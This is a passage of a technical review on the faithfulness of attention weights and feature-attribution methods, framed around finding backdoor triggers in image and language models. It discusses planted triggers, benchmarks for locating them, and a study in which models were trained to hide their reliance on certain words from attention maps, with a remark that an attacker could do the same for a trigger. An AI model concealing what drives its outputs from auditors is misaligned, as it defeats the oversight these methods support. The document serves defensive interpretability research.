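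Both methods still use only the attention weights. They ignore the lengths of the transformed vectors and assume an equal split between attention and the residual stream. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* notes that rollout is also limited because its estimate of how much each part of the input contributes does not depend on which label the model prefers.

In GPT-type language models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The first tokens can therefore receive attention from more positions, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow will favour those tokens unless the analyst corrects for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and compared it with its own method, which manipulates attention and records how the output changes. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for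 the paper's method. The paper did not test flow because its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, which makes it too slow for large language models.

### Adding vectors, gradients and relevance

The obvious fix for the value-vector problem is to measure the length of each position's contribution, ‖αⱼf(xⱼ)‖, instead of the raw weight αⱼ. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on a German-to-English translation model by checking whether attention matched each English word to the right German one. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with lengths, compared with 28.4% for an established alignment program. The reference alignments describe the two languages rather than the model's computation, so the result is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

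Length also leaves out direction. Chlenski and colleagues show why this matters for a choice between two answers. If removing part of the input changes the final vector by Δz, the effect on the prediction is

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

where v is the direction that separates the two answers. A long Δz at right angles to v has no effect, and one that points the opposite way has the opposite effect.

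Gradients can supply the missing direction. A common method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output score y with respect to that weight:

scoreₜ = αₜ · ∂y/∂αₜ

In the BiLSTM classifiers, where the total was α₁u₁ + … + αₙuₙ, the gradient of the total with respect to αₜ is uₜ. Multiplying this gradient by the weight gives αₜuₜ, the position's exact contribution, including its sign. In a transformer, a weight affects the output through all the later layers, so the product is only an estimate based on very small changes in the weight. Some versions use the product from the last attention layer, and others combine the products from every layer.

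Relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, according to fixed rules. Analysts can use the relevance that reaches each attention head as it is or multiply it by the gradient.

### Does the highest score mark support or opposition?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, asked whether the sign of an explanation is right. Their test finds the feature x* with the largest score w(x*), ignoring signs, removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer ŷ:

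ΔC = f(x)ŷ − f(x without x*)ŷ

If the score is positive, the feature should support the answer, so removing it should lower the confidence and make ΔC positive. The explanation fails when w(x*) and ΔC have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature. Their transformers were VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answered questions about images. Their simpler models were mostly recurrent and convolutional networks with an attention layer.

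| Method | Failure rate, simpler models | Failure rate, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.434 |
| Attention × vector length | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Input × gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Relevance × gradient | – | 0.265 |
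| Attention × gradient, all layers | – | 0.212 |

In the transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores, and neither rollout nor vector lengths improved it much. Relevance without gradients also failed 46.1% of the time. The methods that multiplied attention or relevance by a gradient did far better, but even the best got the sign wrong for about a fifth of inputs.

Attention weights are never negative, so the test arguably penalises them for lacking information that nobody expected them to contain. An additional experiment partly answers this objection. On one of the image-question datasets, raw attention failed 40% of the time. Multiplying it by the absolute size of the gradient, which keeps every score positive, reduced this to 25%, and using the signed gradient reduced it to 6%. Since the drop to 25% occurred without any negative scores, gradients also helped to choose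 a better feature to put first. Adding more layers to the simpler networks made nearly all the methods fail more often.

### Should researchers use saliency methods instead?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova ask why anyone should repair attention. In their view, most researchers who use it as an explanation want to find out which input words mattered most, on behalf of a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods, their term for feature attributions on text as well as images, address that question directly. These methods usually take account of the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Attention isn't much more convenient either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that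 researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

Bibal and colleagues reply that models learn attention anyway to improve their performance, so it would be useful if attention could also explain them without extra tools. This is a reason to want attention to explain models, but it isn't evidence that it does. A better reply is that the alternatives also have problems in transformers. Input × gradient, one of the saliency methods Bastings and Filippova describe, failed Liu's test more often than random scores did.

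Neely and colleagues found a similar deterioration. They compared five attribution methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, along with raw attention for the BiLSTM and rollout for DistilBERT. On IMDB reviews, the Kendall's tau between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.73 for the BiLSTM but 0.14 for DistilBERT. The correlation between two versions of SHAP, which are supposed to approximate the same quantity, fell from 0.70 to 0.11. Across five datasets, rollout's agreement with the other methods on DistilBERT ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. Apart from pairs that share an underlying algorithm, the other methods agreed with one another just as poorly, from 0.003 to 0.29.

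Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition, instead of using rank correlation. That would measure plausibility, and it is poor advice for finding a backdoor because the true cause may be something no one would expect.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. According to the paper, gradients fail the first condition because they describe the response to tiny changes, while people want to know about larger ones. Methods that remove words fail the second because they create the unfamiliar inputs that Yang and colleagues object to. Bastings and Filippova also acknowledge this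 problem. They show that saliency methods are designed to answer the right question, but not that any particular method answers it correctly.

### Tests on large language models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Two studies from 2026 test attention on much larger models, and neither gives much support for using it as an explanation.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared raw attention from the last layer with seven other attribution methods and random scores, on versions of Llama (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They measured *sufficiency*, which is how well the model's output is preserved when the input keeps mainly the high-scoring tokens, and *comprehensiveness*, which is how much the output changes when the input loses them. Earlier versions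 of these measures were flawed because methods with higher average scores kept more of the text. In one test, random scores retained 80 words and integrated gradients only 18. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the tokens.

On sufficiency, attention averaged 0.493 on the first model and 0.461 on the second, close to the best methods (0.505 and 0.467) and above random scores (0.427 and 0.365). On comprehensiveness, it was no better than chance, with 0.768 and 0.507 against 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines the attention weight, the value vector and the gradient, scored highest on comprehensiveness, but its lead over random scores was large on the first model (0.919) and slight on the second (0.520). Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text,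 so they are not much help in locating a trigger of a few tokens.

Chlenski and colleagues studied eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main dataset, BoolQ, has 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and recorded how the model's preference between the two answers changed. Attention patterns were very similar across the five models whose weights they could inspect, with a median r² of about 0.90. Even the smallest, which often gave different answers from the others, attended to the same text. But one model's attention barely predicted how removing a sentence would affect another model, with a median r² of 0.005 or less for all three ways of combining the attention weights.

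This is weaker evidence against attention than the figure suggests, for two reasons. First, it compares one model's attention with a different model's behaviour. That can't account for the whole result, because the effects of removing sentences had a median r² of 0.40 between the open models, far above 0.005. Second, the comparison uses signed effects, so attention weights that tracked the size of each effect perfectly, but not its direction, could still score close to zero. The finding does rule out the common inference that models with similar attention patterns must be relying on the same evidence.

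### What attention shows about information flow

Bibal and colleagues divide the research that followed the 2019 papers into six strands: further evidence against attention as an explanation, analyses of why it fails, comparisons between tasks, criticism of the tests, experiments with human judges, and attempts to train models whose attention does explain their decisions. Most of the studies rely on one or two tasks, and few examine models with many attention heads. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing explanations of a single decision, which most of the debate concerns, with explanations of how a model works in general.

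Attention has a better record on the second kind. Bibal and colleagues describe studies of BERT (by Clark and others) and GPT-2 (by Vig and Belinkov) that found heads specialising in particular grammatical relations or parts of speech. They also report that attention's importance depends on the task. Vashishth and others (2019) found that altering the weights substantially harmed performance in translation and in tasks that compare two texts, but not in the classification of single texts. Bastings and Filippova also consider attention's role in a model a legitimate research question.

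This use of attention fits what the weights measure. If a head gives a position a weight of almost zero, it has moved almost no information from there, but a large weight shows only that it could have moved some. The vector lengths help show whether it did. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a map of the exchange that attention makes possible, not as an exact record of changes in the model's internal vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) likewise values rollout in image transformers because it shows relatively directly how information travels between image patches.

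Even this evidence is less reliable when someone has trained a model to conceal what it uses. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and others (2020), who trained several kinds of network, including BERT, on gender-biased data and penalised them for attending to words such as pronouns. The models still relied on those words, but their attention maps no longer showed this, which misled people into thinking that the models were unbiased. Mixing can make this possible in both transformers and BiLSTMs. An attacker who controls a backdoored model's training could add a similar penalty for attending to the trigger.

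## How do feature-attribution methods work, and when do they mislead?

Unlike attention weights, feature attributions are designed to measure how much the output depends on each part of the input, but different methods define this dependence differently. Some measure the effect of a tiny change to a feature, some measure the effect of removing it, and others average over many altered inputs. They can therefore give completely different attributions for the same prediction, even when every calculation is correct.

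In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for one possible output, such as the label "speed limit", and the input x has features x₁ to xₙ.

### Methods based on gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly:

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

In an image, each pixel value is a feature. A word enters a text model as a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, and analysts often use the gradient's length as the word's score. *Gradient × input* multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, using the dot product when the feature is a word. *The elephant in the interpretability room* calls the gradient-only score sensitivity and gradient × input saliency. For the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input (0.1, 2), the sensitivities are 3 and 1, but the saliencies, which here are the features' contributions to the output, are 0.3 and 2.

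Gradient maps of images usually look noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation produces sharper maps by setting negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, a unit that computes max(0, z). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) points out that researchers at first judged such improvements only by eye.

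Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of grids A¹, A², …, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient over the Z cells, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive part:

wₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = max(0, w₁A¹ + w₂A² + …)

The heatmap is coarse because it has one value per cell, and it omits evidence against the label. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the heatmap by the guided backpropagation map.

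Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which compare the input with a baseline x′ that is supposed to contain no information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Gradients at 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so an analyst can check the approximation by summing them.

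Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find real faults. A network that sorted questions by answer type had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The name was a kind of accidental trigger, which the attributions revealed in a question containing it. In a chemistry network, the researchers found a design flaw after noticing that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores.

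They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features equally. Others found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves uniqueness under different sets of conditions. These proofs show which principles lead to a method, but an investigator still has to decide whether those principles fit the question.

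### Methods based on removing features

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, needs only the model's outputs:

Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x without xᵢ)

Testing a model by removing one feature at a time takes n + 1 runs for n features. The analyst must decide how to remove a feature, for example by deleting a word or replacing its vector with zeros, or by replacing part of an image with a grey patch or a blurred copy.

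LIME generates many altered copies z of the input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them by choosing the w and b that minimise

average of [f(z) − (b + w · z)]² + λ‖w‖²

The coefficient wᵢ is the attribution for feature i, and the λ term discourages large coefficients. The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine adding the features to an empty input one at a time and recording how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over every possible order of arrival:

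φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Like integrated gradients, these values are complete. Calculating them exactly requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ sets, so SHAP, the best-known family of tools for computing them, approximates them for large inputs.

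| Method | What the score measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change | Access to the model's internals, one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Evidence for the label in each image region | Internals of a convolutional network, one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in output between baseline and input | Internals, usually 20–300 backward passes |
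| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing one feature | Outputs only, n + 1 runs |
| LIME | Slope of the best linear fit near the input | Outputs only, many runs |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding the feature, over all orders | Outputs only, 2ⁿ runs or a sample |

### A trigger made of two tokens

Suppose a backdoor has two trigger tokens. Let a and b be 1 if the corresponding token is present and 0 if not, and let f be the strength of the target behaviour. Gradients require a and b to vary continuously, so values between 0 and 1 represent a token whose vector has been partly scaled down.

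If either token alone is enough, f = min(1, a + b). With both present, a + b is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change to either token has no effect and both gradients are 0. Removing one token leaves the output at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are also 0. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scales both tokens together by α, from 0 to 1, so the output along the path is min(1, 2α). Each token's gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, which gives each token a score of 0.5.

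If the trigger needs both tokens, f = max(0, a + b − 1). With both present, the gradient for each token is 1, and removing either token lowers the output from 1 to 0. Along the path, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so integrated gradients again give 0.5 each.

| Score for each token | Either suffices, both present | Both needed, both present | Both needed, neither present |
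|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When either token is enough, gradients and leave-one-out miss the trigger, even though the two tokens fully cause the behaviour. Serrano and Smith encountered the same problem with texts in which several sentences each revealed the topic. Integrated gradients find the trigger whether one token is enough or both are needed, but they give the same scores in each case, so they can't show whether deleting one token would disable the trigger. Leave-one-out does show this, so using both methods is more informative than using either alone, but a list of separate scores still can't represent how the tokens combine.

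Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and a zero baseline, where integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

The last column of the table shows the results for someone who has only clean inputs. There is no trigger token to remove, and integrated gradients multiply everything by a difference of 0. If both tokens are required, the gradient is also 0, because a small increase in a and b still leaves their sum below 1. The attributions are correct for this input, but they contain no trace of the backdoor. If either token is enough, the gradient at a = b = 0 is 1, because even a partial token raises the output. But to use that gradient, an investigator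 would have to search through possible tokens, which means reconstructing the trigger rather than locating it in an input.

### Saturation and baselines

The flat region in the first example is a case of *saturation*. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the one-feature function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. A very effective trigger may well cause saturation, since it pushes the probability of the target label close to 1. Plain gradients of that probability could then be least informative for the most effective triggers.

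Integrated gradients avoid this by including the part of the path where the output rises. *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) still lists saturation among the method's weaknesses, because the path can also contain long stretches where the output barely changes. A variant called Left-IG leaves those stretches out.

The baseline can also hide a trigger. The formula multiplies each average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that matches the baseline scores 0 no matter how much the model relies on it. A black trigger patch would therefore score 0 against a black baseline, as Kumari and colleagues' criticism of such baselines implies. Their method adds a second baseline at every step of the path.

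Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near 0. An image altered slightly so that the model no longer recognises it may also give an output near 0, but if it were the baseline, the attributions would reflect the alterations. For text they use vectors of zeros, which don't correspond to any word but are a reasonable choice because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In the two-token example, a baseline that already contained one of the tokens would give misleading scores. If either token alone is enough to make the output 1, the output stays at 1 all the way from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and both tokens score 0.

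### Inputs unlike the training data

Most of these methods run the model on artificial inputs, such as a photograph with a hole in it or one faded halfway to black, so Yang and colleagues' objection to deletion applies to them too. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about Shapley values, whose calculation mixes parts of the input with parts of the baseline, but their own method uses half-faded images, which are also unusual.

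*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three ways to define the output v(S) when some features are absent. An analyst can take the missing values from one fixed baseline, take them from many other examples and average the outputs, or average only over examples that have the same values for the features in S. The third method keeps the inputs realistic but can credit features that the model ignores.

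Suppose a model responds only to a trigger a, so f = a, but the trigger and a timestamp b always appear together, in half of the images in the data. The expected output is 0.5 when neither feature is known and 1 once either is known to be present, so the trigger and the timestamp each get a Shapley value of 0.25. With a fixed baseline of zeros, the values are 1 for the trigger and 0 for the timestamp, but computing them requires running the model on an image with a timestamp and no trigger, which does not occur in the data.

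The remedy in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is to include masked inputs in training, but this is little help to someone who has downloaded a finished model from a stranger.

Each method depends on choices like these, so it is unsurprising that methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and others, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They recommend that researchers report the baseline, the definition of absence and the other choices with every heatmap.

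### Do the maps depend on the model?

A heatmap can look convincing without containing any information about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces a trained network's parameters with random values, from the top layer down, and compares the maps before and after. The other shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. This network has learned nothing general about the images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

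Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the measure. In maps of a bird photograph, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation also stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores, but dropped to about zero almost at once if they included them. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture remains visible in the map even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces maps that look much like some of these.

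In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images influenced the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and would differ from a random network's. In one, each image combined two photographs, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was untrained, but only the espresso when it was trained. Plain gradients did the same, so Yona and Greenfeld doubt that the tests can separate good methods from bad ones.

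In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to the randomisation test itself. Uncorrelated noise gets a nearly perfect score on one of the similarity measures, so a method that returned random pixels would pass easily. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact, and a patch of grass that the lower layers don't respond to stays irrelevant whatever the top layers do. In a network with skip connections, the outputs remained correlated after randomisation, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. When Binder and colleagues covered up parts of images instead, guided backpropagation did much better than gradients or integrated gradients.

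These objections show that the tests can't rank methods, and that passing them proves little. They don't fully answer the evidence against guided backpropagation, because the argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply once every layer is random. The original concern is still reasonable for backdoors, because the backdoor is in the parameters, and a map that barely changes when they do may look the same for a clean model and a backdoored one. A more direct check would compare the maps of two such models on the same triggered image.

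### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves a limit on what SHAP and integrated gradients can reveal. The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and must choose between two possibilities for what would happen if one feature moved within a distance δ of its present value. For example, the user might have to decide whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's credit score.

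The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete. It is also linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range in question. A black image or a set of training examples normally does.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either way within the range and follow simple piecewise-linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

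Let sensitivity be the user's chance of recognising a falling output, and specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the attributions and tossed a coin would do as well, with 0.5 for both.

Two models with a single feature show why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. The first model is f(x) = x, and the second rises as 3x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. Yet increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second, and the gradients differ accordingly (1 and −1). The proof generalises this example by showing that for any local behaviour and any attribution score, some model has both.

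A worst-case result might depend on contrived models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For simple models of the form axⁿ − x with a random a, they prove that under certain conditions the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well each method could tell whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to chance.

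Their alternative is to run the model many times with the feature changed. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a known watermark but not for an unknown trigger.

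SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, completeness and linearity, and fail because of them. Sarpong and Commey are therefore wrong to describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem also doesn't show that attributions can't locate a trigger. It concerns changes near the feature's present value, while removing a trigger is a large change, and its proof covers continuous features, not tokens that are either present or absent. If the baseline were the same input without its trigger, completeness would make the trigger's scores add up to exactly its effect on the output, but anyone who could construct that baseline would already have located the trigger.

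*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. If two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. A single ranking that orders every pair of features must therefore be wrong for some of those models. This is a problem for someone who wants to learn about the data, but less so for an investigator with one suspect model, who needs a ranking that is right for that model, even if a retrained copy would have a different one.

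### Attribution for large language models

A language model's answer consists of many tokens, so the analyst first has to decide what f is. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) holds the response fixed and measures how removing tokens from the prompt changes its probability, which suits locating a trigger. Huang and Chan instead score the prompt separately for each generated token, and they warn that noise can accumulate over the steps. They also point out that removing a word shifts the model's attention to other words, so the change in output reflects both the missing word and the shift in attention. They run some tests with the attention held fixed to separate the two effects.

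Attribution is also more complicated for models that write out their reasoning, because the prompt can influence the answer through the intermediate text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links each piece of generated text to the earlier text it depends on and traces the answer back along these links. On two models with 8 billion parameters, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The comparisons involved replacing sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, which produces unnatural input.

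The redundancy in the either-token example also occurs in practice. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed sentences that attribution methods had picked as important from prompts about people's biographies. Whichever method picked the sentences, removing them could change the output only up to a point, because the models could write plausible text from memory. If removing a sentence has little effect, that therefore doesn't prove the model ignored it.

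Whether an attribution method's biases help or hinder the search for a backdoor depends on the trigger. According to *DMDIntel* (2026), integrated gradients on hate-speech data concentrate on a few explicit slurs and miss words whose importance depends on context. This bias would make a trigger like "BadMagic" easier to find, but a trigger that consists of a writing style harder to find.

Researchers have also begun to score a model's internal features instead of its input words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features. It then changed each feature and measured the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the size of the effects moderately well, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, but failed to predict their direction.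 For a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the SHAP scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effects, compared with 0.41 for the probe's own weights.

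## If the trigger is in the input, do attributions highlight it?

Attribution methods should be best suited to locating triggers. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, give an example of how this can fail. Their network labels any picture with a yellow square in the corner as "tench", a kind of fish. The saliency map for a clean picture of a harvester highlights the harvester, but when the square is added, the map highlights some hay instead of the plainly visible square.

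### Drawing a box around the trigger

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in three image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, using ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Of their 36 models, 18 had a single target label and a grey square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and appeared either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other 18 had eight target labels each, and the trigger's colour, texture or shape determined which label the model gave.

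They applied seven methods to 100 test pictures. Four use gradients (the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM). The other three alter the picture and record the output (occlusion, LIME and feature ablation, which removes predefined groups of pixels). An edge-finding program then drew a rectangle around the most salient area of each heatmap.

The first measure is overlap, the area shared by the rectangle and the trigger divided by the total area they cover together. The second is the recovery rate, which is how often the model returned to the right label after Lin and colleagues replaced the pixels inside the rectangle with those of the original picture.

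Overlap and recovery rate can differ a lot. Suppose a square trigger is 40 pixels wide, with an area of 1,600 pixels. A 60-pixel box that contains all of it has an overlap of 1,600/3,600, or 0.44, and a 20-pixel box inside it has an overlap of 400/1,600, or 0.25. Both scores are low, but restoring the pixels in the larger box removes the whole trigger, while restoring those in the smaller box leaves three quarters of it in place. With a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 had an overlap of only 0.16 but a recovery rate of 1.00.

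These are some of the recovery rates for the models with one target label:

| Model and trigger | Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, corner, 20 pixels | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, corner, 60 pixels | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, random position, 60 pixels | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, random position, 20 pixels | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
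| AlexNet, random position, 60 pixels | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's detailed results don't fully support the claim in its abstract that "only a model-free approach can uncover the entire trigger region". The approach is LIME, which is model-free in that it needs only the model's outputs. LIME had the best recovery rate for 14 of the 18 models with eight target labels, and its rate was at least 0.96 for 16 of the 18. But it was best for only eight of the models with one target label. On VGG-16 with a corner trigger, its recovery rate fell from 0.98 to 0.60 as the square grew from 20 to 60 pixels. On AlexNet with a large square at a random position, its rate was 0.64, compared with 0.98 for the plain gradient.

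The overlap scores support the verdict even less. LIME's average overlap ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 across the 36 models, and LIME scored highest of the seven methods on only two of them. A method that reliably uncovered the entire trigger would score close to 1. Lin and colleagues report that LIME's box often matched the trigger exactly, so its accuracy must have varied widely from picture to picture. Their results support the narrower conclusion that LIME was usually good at finding small triggers and that no method was best for every model.

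Occlusion slides a window across the picture in fixed steps, and feature ablation divides the picture into a fixed grid, so a trigger at a random position can straddle several windows or cells. This helps explain why occlusion's recovery rate on VGG-16 was 0.45 for a large square in the corner and 0.09 for one at a random position. The gradient maps for VGG-16 marked only the edges of the large square in the corner.

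### A comparison with an edge detector

In 2023, Casper and colleagues compared attribution methods with a simple edge detector, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. An attribution method that does no better than the edge detector adds little to what anyone could learn from the picture alone.

They tested 16 methods from Captum, a widely used software library. Ten use gradients and six alter the input. The test used two networks with the same planted patch triggers, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and 100 pictures from classes other than the target. For each picture, they made a correct map with a value of 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and calculated its Pearson correlation with each method's map.

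Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and an approximation of Shapley values beat it on average, by modest margins. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, did not.

This is a poor result, because the edge detector was probably at a disadvantage. Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of the patches during training so that the network would not learn to associate sharp edges with the target label. If the test patches were blurred the same way, their outlines were harder for an edge detector to detect.

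However, the scoring penalised maps that highlighted only part of a patch. The patches were 64 pixels wide in pictures 224 pixels wide, so they covered about 8% of the area. A map that marked one quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of 0.48 with a map of the whole patch. If the network recognised the smiley-face emoji by its mouth, a map marking only the mouth would be right, and its low score would be misleading. Negative attributions inside the patch also lower the correlation, even if those pixels affect the model's output.

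Casper and colleagues knew of no earlier debugging test that included occlusion, but Lin and colleagues had tested it three years before, with mixed results. The two studies used different patches and measures, so occlusion's success in 2023 may not carry over to other triggers. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion is known to perform poorly on small features, large features and sets of features.

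### Ranking the pixels

Yang and colleagues designed their 2024 benchmark, BackX, around four requirements. A test should leave the model unchanged, keep its inputs close to the training data, have a known correct answer, and use a score that changes whenever the attributions do. They argue that Lin's test falls short on two of these, because it doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction, and its score, a ratio of areas, is too coarse to reflect many differences between maps.

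Their test starts from a clean picture x and the same picture with the trigger, x̃. An attribution method ranks the pixels of x̃, and a mask S marks the top k%. The test then replaces those pixels with the clean ones:

x̂ = x̃ · (1 − S) + x · S

If the method has found the trigger, the restored picture x̂ should be almost the same as the clean picture x. One score is the attack success rate on x̂, which should be low. Another is *trigger recall*, the share of the trigger's pixels that are in the top k% by attribution. A third measures how far the model's scores for the target label and the true label have returned to their values on x. The replacement pixels come from x, so they don't leave the grey holes and black patches that make deletion tests hard to interpret.

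Yang and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The trigger was either a watermark blended into the picture at half strength or an invisible pattern that a separate network generated for each picture. With the watermark, gradient methods and variants of integrated gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM and a similar method, both of which produce coarse regional maps. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and integrated gradients did best on GTSRB, but integrated gradients were more stable across datasets. The fine-grained methods could also find the invisible patterns, although the two coarse methods were competitive there.

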